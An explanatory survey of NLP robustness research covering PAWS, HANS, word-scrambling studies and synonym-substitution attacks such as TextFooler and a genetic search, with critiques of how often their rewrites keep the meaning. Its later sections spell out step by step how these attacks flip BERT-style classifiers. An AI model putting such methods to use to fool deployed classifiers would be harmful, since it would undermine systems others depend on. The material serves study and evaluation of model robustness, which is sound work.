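Ordinary test data rarely exposes a model's reliance on shared words. Of roughly 400,000 question pairs in the Quora data, Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 with identical words, and only 20% of those were not paraphrases. A detector that labeled all 1,000 as paraphrases would make about 200 mistakes, or one for every 2,000 pairs in the collection. Most of the other non-paraphrases are related questions that differ in at least one important word, so comparing words works well on them too. Training on this data therefore does almost nothing to teach a model that word order matters.

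### Building PAWS

Zhang and colleagues built PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, to supply the missing pairs. A program reordered sentences from Quora and Wikipedia, and people checked the results. "Flights from New York to Florida" would go through these steps:

1. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and another program marks the names of people, places and organisations. This gives a template: noun, "from"-type preposition, place, "to", place.
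2. The program groups the words by tag. "New York" and "Florida" share a group, and every other word is alone in its group.
3. It fills the template from left to right and uses each word once. A language model scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the 100 most natural ones. Here the only new sentence it can produce is "flights from Florida to New York".
4. It keeps the new sentence if its log-probability is at most 3 below the original's, which makes it at least about a twentieth as probable.
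5. Reviewers who can't see the original accept, correct or reject the new sentence.
6. Five people judge whether the two sentences mean the same. The pair stays only if at least four agree.

Only about 3% of the source sentences gave a usable swap. Reviewers then rejected 12% of the 16,280 new Quora sentences and 5% of the 50,000 from Wikipedia. The agreement rule removed more pairs. In one, the first question asks why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swaps the two centuries. This pair was removed because only three of the five judges said the questions differ in meaning.

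Most swaps changed the meaning. Judges found no paraphrase in 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs, so a model could have scored well by rejecting every pair. To add true paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues back-translated Wikipedia sentences through German and kept results that shared nearly all their words with the original. They also made sure that at least half of these pairs differed in word order, which they measured by linking each word in one sentence to the same word in the other and counting how many pairs of links crossed.

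Word order can be compared by drawing a line from each word in one phrase to the same word in another and counting the pairs of lines that cross. For "flights from New York to Florida", six of the 15 pairs cross when the other phrase is "flights to Florida from New York", which means the same thing, and five cross when it is "flights from Florida to New York", which reverses the route. The paraphrase is reordered more, so a model can't identify it by measuring how far the words have moved.

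Judges accepted 94.9% of the 26,897 back-translated pairs as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues then paired swapped sentences with back-translations of the same original. If the swapped sentence differed in meaning from the original and the back-translation didn't, the two had to differ in meaning, so they could be labeled a non-paraphrase pair without further judging. The Wikipedia version, PAWS-Wiki, has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The Quora version, PAWS-QQP, has 12,665 pairs, 31.3% of them paraphrases. It contains no back-translations because the translation programs handled Quora questions badly.

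### Accuracy before and after training on PAWS

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the ordinary Quora data and tested them on 677 PAWS-QQP pairs. They then added the other 11,988 pairs to the training data and tested again.

| Model | Uses order across the sentence | Compares words between sentences | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS-QQP, Quora training only | PAWS-QQP, PAWS added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
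| Word counts | No | No | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent network | Yes | No | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | Yes | No | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| Decomposable Attention | No | Yes | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | Yes | Yes | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | Yes | Yes | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

If the test pairs have the same mix as PAWS-QQP overall, a program that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%. After training on Quora alone, all six models scored much closer to 31% than to the 50% expected from random guessing. They were labeling nearly every pair a paraphrase, as a model that relies on shared words would.

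ESIM and Decomposable Attention improved by about 28 and 34 points but still scored slightly below a program that labels every pair a non-paraphrase. Both became better at ranking true paraphrases above the other pairs, but only DIIN and BERT clearly learned to separate paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

The word-count model learned almost nothing because it labels two sentences paraphrases if their word profiles are similar enough, and reordering barely changes those profiles. It scored 55.8% on PAWS-Wiki, the same as rejecting every pair. Decomposable Attention, which matches words between the sentences but ignores their positions, reached only 57.1%. It reached 68.6% when Zhang and colleagues gave it word representations from a recurrent network, which reflect the surrounding words. This comparison is better evidence about structure than the table, because most of the model stayed the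 same.

Model size mattered less. DIIN has 590,000 parameters and no pretraining, while BERT has over 100 million parameters, yet their scores on PAWS-QQP are so close that 677 pairs are too few to show a reliable difference.

Training data mattered at least as much as model structure. BERT could use word order, but the Quora data did not train it to do so. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised its accuracy on word-scrambled pairs by more than 50 points and left its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs at 90.5%.

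### The same shortcut in textual entailment

Models can rely on shared words in textual entailment too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three shortcuts in MNLI, the largest entailment dataset in GLUE. A model could assume that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete clause inside it. The table shows how many MNLI training examples support and contradict each assumption, and how BERT performed on new pairs where the assumption fails.

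| Assumed to follow from the premise | Example of a wrong inference | For | Against | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 | 4% |
| Any complete clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 | 16% |

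In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these pairs correctly by learning a separate rule about "not" and still rely on the shortcut for other pairs.

The new pairs come from HANS, a dataset for which McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 templates. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that common sense about doctors and actors would not help. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 95–99% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works. It got every pair wrong that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

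HANS is harder for people than MNLI, but people make different mistakes from models. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers scored 75% when the shortcut gave the right answer and 77% when it didn't, so the shortcuts don't explain their errors.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to MNLI's training data, and BERT got almost everything right. Decomposable Attention got only 26% right on the pairs where the shared-word shortcut fails, for the same reason it did badly on PAWS.

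They also tested BERT on templates withheld from training. BERT correctly rejected every subject-object swap without having trained on any. But when the training data included passive sentences with only one of the two labels, BERT scored 0% on passives with the other label, whichever label they withheld. It had apparently learned to give all passives the same answer. On pairs from another dataset, which compare things such as a cat and a dog, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

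### Scrambled, replaced and missing words

PAWS and HANS keep their sentences grammatical. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) instead randomly shuffled the words of one sentence in examples that BERT and two related models had classified correctly. In five of the six GLUE tasks with two possible labels, 76–89% of the predictions stayed the same. In the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7%, about chance, so the models could detect scrambled order when the task required it.

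For Quora questions, 83.2% of the predictions stayed the same after shuffling. Half of these pairs were not duplicates, and shuffling shouldn't turn them into duplicates. Even if the models kept all of those predictions, they must still have labeled at least 66% of the true duplicates as duplicates after the shuffle. One of the scrambled questions reads "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" A reader can guess the original, so the label should arguably stay the same.

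Swapping two nouns is a fairer test, because the question stays grammatical but its meaning usually changes. For example, a swap can produce "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which is not a duplicate of a question about marijuana and lung cancer. The models' predictions stayed the same for 86.9% of pairs after such swaps, so they still labeled at least 74% of the former duplicates as duplicates.

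Pham and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Models like BERT contain attention heads, components that let each word draw on information from other words. In a task about whether a sentence answers a question, 15 of the 144 heads in one model linked similar words in the two texts regardless of position. Switching these heads off reduced accuracy on examples the model had originally got right from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%.

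In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested entailment by scrambling each MNLI pair in 100 ways. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, gave the correct label to at least one scrambled version. That figure means very little by itself, because 100 random guesses among the three labels would almost certainly include at least one correct answer.

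On average, RoBERTa labelled 70.7% of the scrambled versions correctly when it had labelled the original pair correctly, and 38.3% when it had not. A model that used only word counts would score 100% and 0%, so RoBERTa used word order to some extent. Two experts labelled 58% and 38% of a sample of scrambled pairs correctly, but comparing them with RoBERTa is unfair to the experts because Sinha and colleagues had picked pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly.

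Models also give too little weight to some words. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) asked a visual question-answering model how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. It correctly answered "very", and gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were. When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet", 75.6% of the originally correct answers stayed the same. The model relied on the picture and on general words such as "how", "what" and "many". It kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when given no question.

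This reliance also made the model oversensitive. When Mudrakarta and colleagues put "in not many words" before every question, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 32.5%. The prefix "answer this", which contains none of the words the model relied on, lowered accuracy only to 55.7%.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened SQuAD questions by repeatedly removing one of the words least important to the model, as long as its answer stayed the same. The questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored an F1 of 31.7 on the shortened questions, compared with 80.6 on the full ones. Because the search looks for removals that preserve the answer, it doesn't show how a model responds to an ordinary missing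 word. But the high confidence on "did" shows that the model wasn't basing its confidence on the question.

Several of these researchers tried to make models more sensitive to word order by training them on scrambled text. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had changed places, and then trained it on the Quora task. The share of its correct predictions that stayed the same after shuffling fell from 87.7% to 77.1%, with no loss of performance on normal questions. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on scrambled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled scrambled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every scrambled pair the same label. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) later added a separate "invalid" label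 for scrambled inputs.

Learning to reject nonsense is easier than learning how word order affects meaning, though. A model could reject every scrambled sentence and still treat "flights from Florida to New York" as a paraphrase of "flights from New York to Florida", since both are good English.

### What training on PAWS teaches

PAWS avoids that problem, but a model might still learn patterns left by the programs that made the pairs. In PAWS-Wiki, how a pair was made largely predicts its label, since 88% of swaps change the meaning and about 95% of back-translations keep it. Zhang and colleagues used this to produce 656,000 extra training pairs, labeled only by the method that made them. Training first on these pairs raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS-Wiki from 90.4% to 91.9%, and the simple recurrent network's from 71.1% to 80.8%.

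A model that could recognise machine-translated English would therefore have a useful clue. Pairing swapped sentences with back-translations weakens the clue but doesn't remove it. The clue can't explain BERT's 85.0% on PAWS-QQP, because every pair in that dataset came from swapping.

Models trained on PAWS could also learn the opposite of the Quora shortcut, that two sentences with the same words probably differ in meaning. About 8% of the training pairs consist of two identical sentences, because reviewers sometimes "corrected" a swapped sentence back to the original. Zhang and colleagues removed these pairs from the test data but kept them for training because, they explain, a model trained without them would give identical sentences a low similarity score. This suggests that the reversed shortcut was a real risk.

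Training on one version of PAWS and testing on the other is a partial check. Zhang and colleagues did this with DIIN and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases. A random ranking scores about 31% on PAWS-QQP and 44% on PAWS-Wiki.

| DIIN's training data | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Quora only | 32.4% | 46.0% |
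| Quora and PAWS-QQP | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| Quora and PAWS-Wiki | 58.5% | 92.9% |
| Quora and both | 87.0% | 93.4% |

On each version, training on the other version gives a little over half the improvement that training on the same version gives. So the model learned something that applies to both questions and encyclopedia sentences. This could include patterns left by the swapping program, since it produced material for both. A test on pairs written by people would better show how much of the improvement depends on those patterns.

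Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa on text with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal PAWS-Wiki pairs. It reached 89.7%, compared with 94.5% after normal pretraining. A version with no information about word positions reached 57.2%, barely better than labelling every pair a non-paraphrase. PAWS-Wiki therefore does require word order, but a model can learn most of what it needs from the 49,401 training pairs. It may not need much grammar if tracking which name comes after "from" is often enough.

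Some of the sentences are also unnatural. A program that swaps names and adjectives turns "Although interchangeable, the body pieces on the 2 cars are not similar" into a claim few people would think to compare with the original. Only about 3% of sentences allowed a swap, so although PAWS is a good test of whether a model can use word order, it is a poor guide to how often the model's users will encounter the problem.

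The complaint about noise is less serious. Jayawardena and Yapa (2024), in *ParaFusion*, call a considerable portion of PAWS noisy but rate the labelled portion as high quality. Their criticism fits the 656,000 pairs that nobody checked, not the human-judged pairs behind the published results. They also found that PAWS-Wiki's paraphrases vary little in structure. Turning one sentence's parse into the other's took 9.5 edits on average, compared with 27.0 for paraphrases that ChatGPT wrote from PAWS sentences. This is a drawback for training a paraphrase generator, but Zhang and colleagues wanted pairs with nearly the same words. As a result, we can't tell from a high PAWS score whether a model recognises a paraphrase in different words.

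### Paraphrases with few shared words

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, tested for exactly that. A detector that counts shared words wrongly accepts many PAWS pairs, and it should wrongly reject theirs. They asked crowd workers to rewrite a sentence so that it kept its meaning but looked as different as possible. Two programs judged each attempt. A version of RoBERTa trained on entailment decided whether each sentence entailed the other, which was their definition of a paraphrase. BLEURT, a program that scores the similarity of two sentences, measured how much they resembled each other. For a BLEURT score b, workers earned

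reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

dollars, where m is 1 if the sentences entail each other and 0 if they don't. A score of 0 earned 25 cents, a score of −1 earned 99 cents, and anything above 0.5 earned nothing. One worker turned "So, can we please get out of here?" into "So is it okay if we please go?", which scored −0.064 and would have been worth 34 cents.

The task was hard, and only 53% of 5,007 attempts kept the meaning and were different enough to count. A smaller RoBERTa model trained on Twitter data to identify paraphrases got an F1 of 0.746 on all the attempts, below the 0.784 it would have got by always answering "paraphrase". Its answers still correlated weakly with the labels, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.

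Training on 3,746 such pairs written by people raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.44 on attempts held out for testing. Training on about 63,000 pairs from a paraphrase generator raised it only to 0.37, perhaps because few of them differed as much in wording. Training on all the new data together raised it to 0.53.

The weak point is the automatic judge, which accepted "Fracture a leg!" as a paraphrase of "Break a leg!" and rejected a rewrite that only added "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale". HANS had shown that entailment models can depend heavily on shared words. A judge that does this would make most of its mistakes on pairs that share few words, which are the pairs this test is meant to collect. The same judge labelled both the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from learning to reproduce its labels.

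## Synonym-substitution attacks and whether their rewrites kept the meaning, 2018 to 2021

Replacing words with synonyms is the easiest way to rewrite a text automatically, and from 2018 researchers published a series of programs that did this to make classifiers fail. These programs, called attacks, take a text that a classifier labels correctly and replace words until the label changes. Many attacks succeeded on more than 80% of texts. But when other researchers showed the results to people, they found that many of the rewrites did not mean the same as the originals.

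### A genetic search for synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that needs only a model's outputs and its confidence in them. It changes one word at a time:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words that have many close neighbours.
2. It looks up the eight nearest words in a version of the GloVe vectors that has synonyms moved together and antonyms moved apart, an adjustment known as counter-fitting.
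3. A language model keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words.
4. The attack keeps whichever of the four most raises the model's confidence in the wrong label.

The attack makes 60 altered copies of the text in this way. If none of them flips the label, it makes a new generation from them. To make each new copy, it picks two existing copies, favouring those that came closest to a flip, takes each word from one or the other, and then changes one more word. This can combine useful changes from different copies. The search stops at a flip or after 20 generations.

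The attack changed the label a recurrent network gave to 97% of 1,000 film reviews it had originally classified correctly, replacing 14.7% of their words on average. Making the same single-word changes without breeding new rewrites from earlier ones succeeded on 52%. The attack succeeded on 70% of textual entailment examples, where sentences averaged nine words and left less room for changes. Some of the model's errors are hard to excuse. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The model labelled it positive after the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters".

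Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how different each altered review was from the original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

### TextFooler

The best-known successor is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed to need far fewer queries to the model. It concentrates on the words that matter most to the prediction:

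1. It deletes each word w in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label Y falls: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion alone flips the label, it adds the rise in confidence in the new label.
2. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors.
3. It keeps those with the same part of speech.
4. It puts each into the sentence and discards those that lower a sentence-similarity score too far.
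5. If any remaining candidate flips the label, it takes the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, and moves on to the next word.

Both similarity scores are cosines of the angle between two vectors, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after the attack. The number of words changed is approximate because it is the average share of words changed multiplied by the average length.

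| Data | Words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% (about 3) |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% (about 13) |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% (about 21) |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% (about 9) |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% (about 100) |
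| Entailment, image captions | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% (1 or 2) |

Older models did even worse. A recurrent network's accuracy on the full-length film reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. Jin and colleagues also asked people to label altered texts, and their labels matched the originals' for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of entailment pairs.

### One sentence by hand

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists ten random attempts by TextFooler to fool BERT. One starts from "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", which BERT labelled negative with 83.9% confidence. The starting sentence and the outcome are real, but the numbers in between are invented to show the method.

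| Word deleted | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.84 | |
| hardly | 0.20 | (0.84 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.16) = 1.28 |
| ho-hum | 0.55 | 0.84 − 0.55 = 0.29 |
| memorable | 0.75 | 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09 |

"Hardly" comes first. Suppose that words had vectors of only two numbers, and that "hardly" was (0.6, 0.8), "barely" (0.8, 0.6) and "just" (0.96, 0.28). Each has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products:

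- hardly and barely: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- hardly and just: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80
- barely and just: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.94

"Barely" can mean "hardly" or "only just", so vectors that pull synonyms together may place "hardly" close to "just" despite their different meanings. Replacing "hardly" with "just" passes the part-of-speech check because both are adverbs, and it changes the sentence score little because the other seven words stay the same. "Barely memorable" would have kept the review negative and probably wouldn't have flipped the label. TextFooler used "just" instead, and BERT labelled the result positive with 99.8% confidence.

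That label is defensible, since the rewrite now describes the film as barely memorable, but the attack counts it as an error by BERT. Other rewrites among the ten are clearly worse, such as "beautifully articulated portrayals" turning into "terribly jointed portrayals". At least one rewrite looks fair. It changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT changed its label.

### Worst case and average case

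Let R(x) be the set of rewrites that the rules allow for a text x. A test that rewrites at random is an average-case test, which estimates the share of R(x) that makes the model fail, averaged over texts. An attack is a worst-case test, which reports the share of texts for which at least one rewrite in R(x) makes the model fail. The worst-case figure can never be lower than the average-case figure, and it is often far higher because R(x) is so large. A text with ten replaceable words and four candidates for each has 5¹⁰ − 1 rewrites, nearly ten million, and the attack succeeds if it finds one that makes the model fail.

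Jin and colleagues showed part of the gap with a control in which they changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by importance.

| BERT's correct answers lost | Most important words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 87% | 21% |
| News topics | 87% | 14% |
| Entailment, image captions | 96% | 34% |

For the right-hand column, the program still picked the most damaging replacement for each word, so even those results don't show an average case. Choosing the replacements at random too would presumably do less harm.

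The failures also tend to be specific to one model. Jin and colleagues altered full-length film reviews to fool BERT, then gave them to two older models, which labelled 84–85% of them correctly.

A spammer can try many wordings, so the designer of a spam filter needs to know how it performs in the worst case. Certified defences try to guarantee worst-case performance for a fixed list of synonyms. Ordinary users don't search for wordings that fail, so average performance is a better guide for them.

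Invalid rewrites distort the result of a worst-case search much more than that of a random test. If a perfect classifier is tested on 1,000 allowed rewrites of each text, of which 990 keep the correct label and 10 reverse it, it will correctly change its output on those 10. The flip rate on randomly chosen rewrites is then 1%. A thorough search finds one of the 10 for every text, so its success rate is 100%, but every success is invalid. Most of an attack's successes can therefore be invalid even when its filter lets through only a few invalid rewrites.

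### Judging an attack by the meaning it keeps

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed scoring attacks on both sides. They studied machine translation, where a good attack should keep the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let s be the similarity between the original source and its rewrite, from 0 to 1. Let d be the relative fall in the translation's similarity to a reference translation. If the original translation scores 0.60 and the new one 0.45, then d = (0.60 − 0.45)/0.60 = 0.25. The attack's success is

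S = s + d

An attack that changes nothing has s = 1 and d = 0, so S = 1. A score above 1 means that the translation lost more meaning than the source did.

They attacked translation systems by changing up to three words per sentence in three ways. For the French for "Why do this?", an unrestricted search replaced "pourquoi" (why) with "construisant" (building). A search limited to the ten nearest words in vector space chose "interrogez" (interrogate). A third method only swapped letters inside words, giving "puorquoi". For French to English with a word-based recurrent network, the results were:

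| Kind of change | Source similarity s | Relative loss d | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| Nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |

Only letter swaps consistently scored above 1 across models and languages. Restricting replacements to nearby words preserved slightly more of the source's meaning, but it damaged the translation less than it damaged the source.

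The similarity score counts shared runs of characters, so it tends to rate typing errors higher than synonyms. Michel and colleagues chose it because it correlated best with human ratings, though only at 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. By a different score, nearest-word substitutions kept the meaning of Czech and German sources better than swapped letters did.

For a classifier, d is 1 if the label flips and 0 if it doesn't. Every flip would then score above 1 unless the source similarity was zero, so evaluators would have to decide how much similarity to require.

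### Stricter limits on the same attacks

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful rewrites for each combination of attack and dataset and highlighted the changes. Ten people rated each rewrite on whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of the genetic attack's.

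The wording of the question probably explains some of the difference from earlier checks. People tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if a changed word reverses the meaning. Jin and colleagues had asked about similarity, and the ratings for film reviews averaged 0.91 out of 1.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose new limits for TextFooler, leaving its search method unchanged. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They reported TextFooler's original minimum word similarity as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7.

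| Attack on BERT | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning kept (1–5), original | Meaning kept, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment, image captions | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |

The word-similarity limit reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on single-sentence film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. TextFooler had also looked better than the genetic attack because its limits were looser. Under identical limits, the genetic search had a slightly higher success rate than TextFooler (95.0% versus 91.1% with loose limits, and 12.0% versus 10.6% with strict ones), though it needed far more queries.

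A strict limit throws out good rewrites along with bad ones, so the missing 76 points on single-sentence reviews can't all be attributed to invalid rewrites. "Presentable date film" was among the rewrites it blocked. Some failures remained under the limit, such as BERT changing its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found a more basic flaw in TextFooler: it compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so small losses of meaning can add up. Its minimum sentence similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between sentence vectors. Three such steps in the same direction would make 86 degrees, a similarity of 0.07. When Hauser and colleagues compared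 every version with the original and kept the same thresholds, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

The replacements were also often rare words. In the news data, the words TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times in training, and their replacements a median of 18 times. The attack therefore partly exposes poor handling of rare words, which is a narrower weakness than an inability to handle paraphrases.

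Hauser and colleagues' main estimate, that 96–99% of successful attacks are invalid, is less convincing. Workers rated individual substitutions in context, and 24% of TextFooler's scored at least "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then counted a rewrite as valid only if every substitution was valid, and treated the substitutions as independent. If a share q of substitutions is valid, a rewrite with i substitutions is valid with probability qⁱ. With ten changed words, q = 0.9 gives only 35%, and q = 0.24 gives less than one in a million. The formula therefore gives rewrites with many substitutions a low probability of being valid, even when a clumsy word or two would not change the overall meaning.

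Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the lists of candidates. One widely used attack takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. The attack ignores which sense applies. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under another. Of the 26,600 replacements this attack made in news articles, 20.2% matched the sense in the text and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. Of a word's 30 near neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, only about one on average was a WordNet synonym in any sense. These counts probably understate how many substitutes were acceptable, because a program guessed the senses and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, but they still explain why the filters had so many substitutions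 to remove.

Later attacks mostly raised the success rate further. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports a success rate above 90% on every model and dataset tested, but acknowledges that some candidate replacements are still not synonyms.

### Adversarial GLUE

For the Adversarial GLUE dataset, Wang and colleagues had crowd workers check the rewrites that programs generated by changing words or sentence structure. To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of ordinary training examples correctly. The dataset has 4,978 test examples across five GLUE tasks. Wang and colleagues included 1,013 of these without a human check because the only change was an added distraction, such as a random web address or "and true is true", which should not affect the correct label. Other examples come from earlier tests built largely by hand.

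As with SCPN's rewrites, automatic filters removed most of the generated examples before anyone judged their meaning, so the detailed figures don't support the best-known finding, that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled people. Out of every 100 successful TextFooler attacks on film-review sentences, 64 were removed because they failed to fool the other classifiers and 11 because they changed more than 15% of the words. People judged the other 25. They agreed on a different label for 5, too few of them agreed on any label for 11, and 9 passed, about 37% of those judged. Across the five tasks, between 22% and 43% of the judged examples passed. For an attack that makes typing errors, the range was 46% to 78%, which supports Michel and colleagues' finding that misspellings keep the meaning better than substituting nearby words.

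The 37% probably understates the share of all TextFooler's successful rewrites that are valid. A rewrite that reverses a review's meaning should change every good classifier's prediction, so keeping only the rewrites that fool all the classifiers favours invalid ones.

### Three replies

One defense of these attacks is that a rewrite only has to keep the correct label, which is the standard for an invariance test. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) defines validity this way for sentiment. By that standard, the early figures of 92% look good, and the ratings from Morris and colleagues are stricter than the task requires. This defense is stronger for sentiment, where "kids" and "youngsters" are interchangeable, than for entailment, where Jin and colleagues admit that changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" can change the right answer.

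Searching also selects texts in which even a modest swap can change the meaning. *Double Perturbation* (2021) describes a search for sentences, close to the originals, in which one synonym swap changes the model's prediction. People gave the same sentiment before and after the swap for 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of those the search found.

People also disagree about texts that nobody has altered. In the ratings by Morris and colleagues, the most popular of the five answers got only about five of the ten votes. The qualified workers for Adversarial GLUE averaged 89.2% accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences and 80.4% on one entailment task. If they erred independently, at least four out of five would choose the correct label for

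0.892⁵ + 5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 ≈ 91%

of the film-review sentences, and for about 75% of the entailment pairs. The corresponding pass rates for TextFooler were 37% and 22%. Ordinary disagreement therefore accounts for only a small part of the rejections. Nor are bad rewrites peculiar to machines: in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who replaced words to fool a sentiment classifier preserved the sentiment less well than the programs did.

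The strongest reply is that models still fail after people have removed the bad examples. BERT averaged 85.8% on ordinary GLUE tasks and 33.7% on their adversarial versions. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT and the best model that Wang and colleagues tested, fell from 92.7% to 60.9%. These averages include the unchecked distractions, but on the kinds of rewrite that people had filtered, BERT still scored only 32–46% and DeBERTa 57–75%. Invalid rewrites can't explain drops of that size. The scores don't estimate how often models fail in use, because most of the examples were chosen for fooling BERT-family classifiers. But ELECTRA, which played no part in choosing them, still fell from 93.2% to 41.7%, so the weaknesses are not confined to the classifiers under attack.

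Readers may notice a change even when it preserves the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that 378 participants recognised 60.3% of altered texts from nine attacks as computer-altered. This is a problem for an attacker who needs to avoid suspicion, but an awkward sentence can still be a fair test if its correct label is clear.

### Reading a flip rate

A flip rate needs a validity rate beside it, and the right way to combine them depends on the kind of test.

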